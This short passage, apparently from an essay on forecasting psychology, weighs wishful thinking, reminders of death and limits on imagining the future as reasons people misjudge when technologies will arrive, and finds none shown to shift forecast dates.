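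Wishful thinking has the best experimental support of the proposed causes, at least when people care strongly and have to choose a single answer. The evidence that reminders of death change people's beliefs is poor. People find it hard to picture the distant future, but the difficulty starts well before most of them expect to die. None of these experiments and surveys has shown that a wish, a fear or a limit on imagination changed the date anyone gave for a technology.
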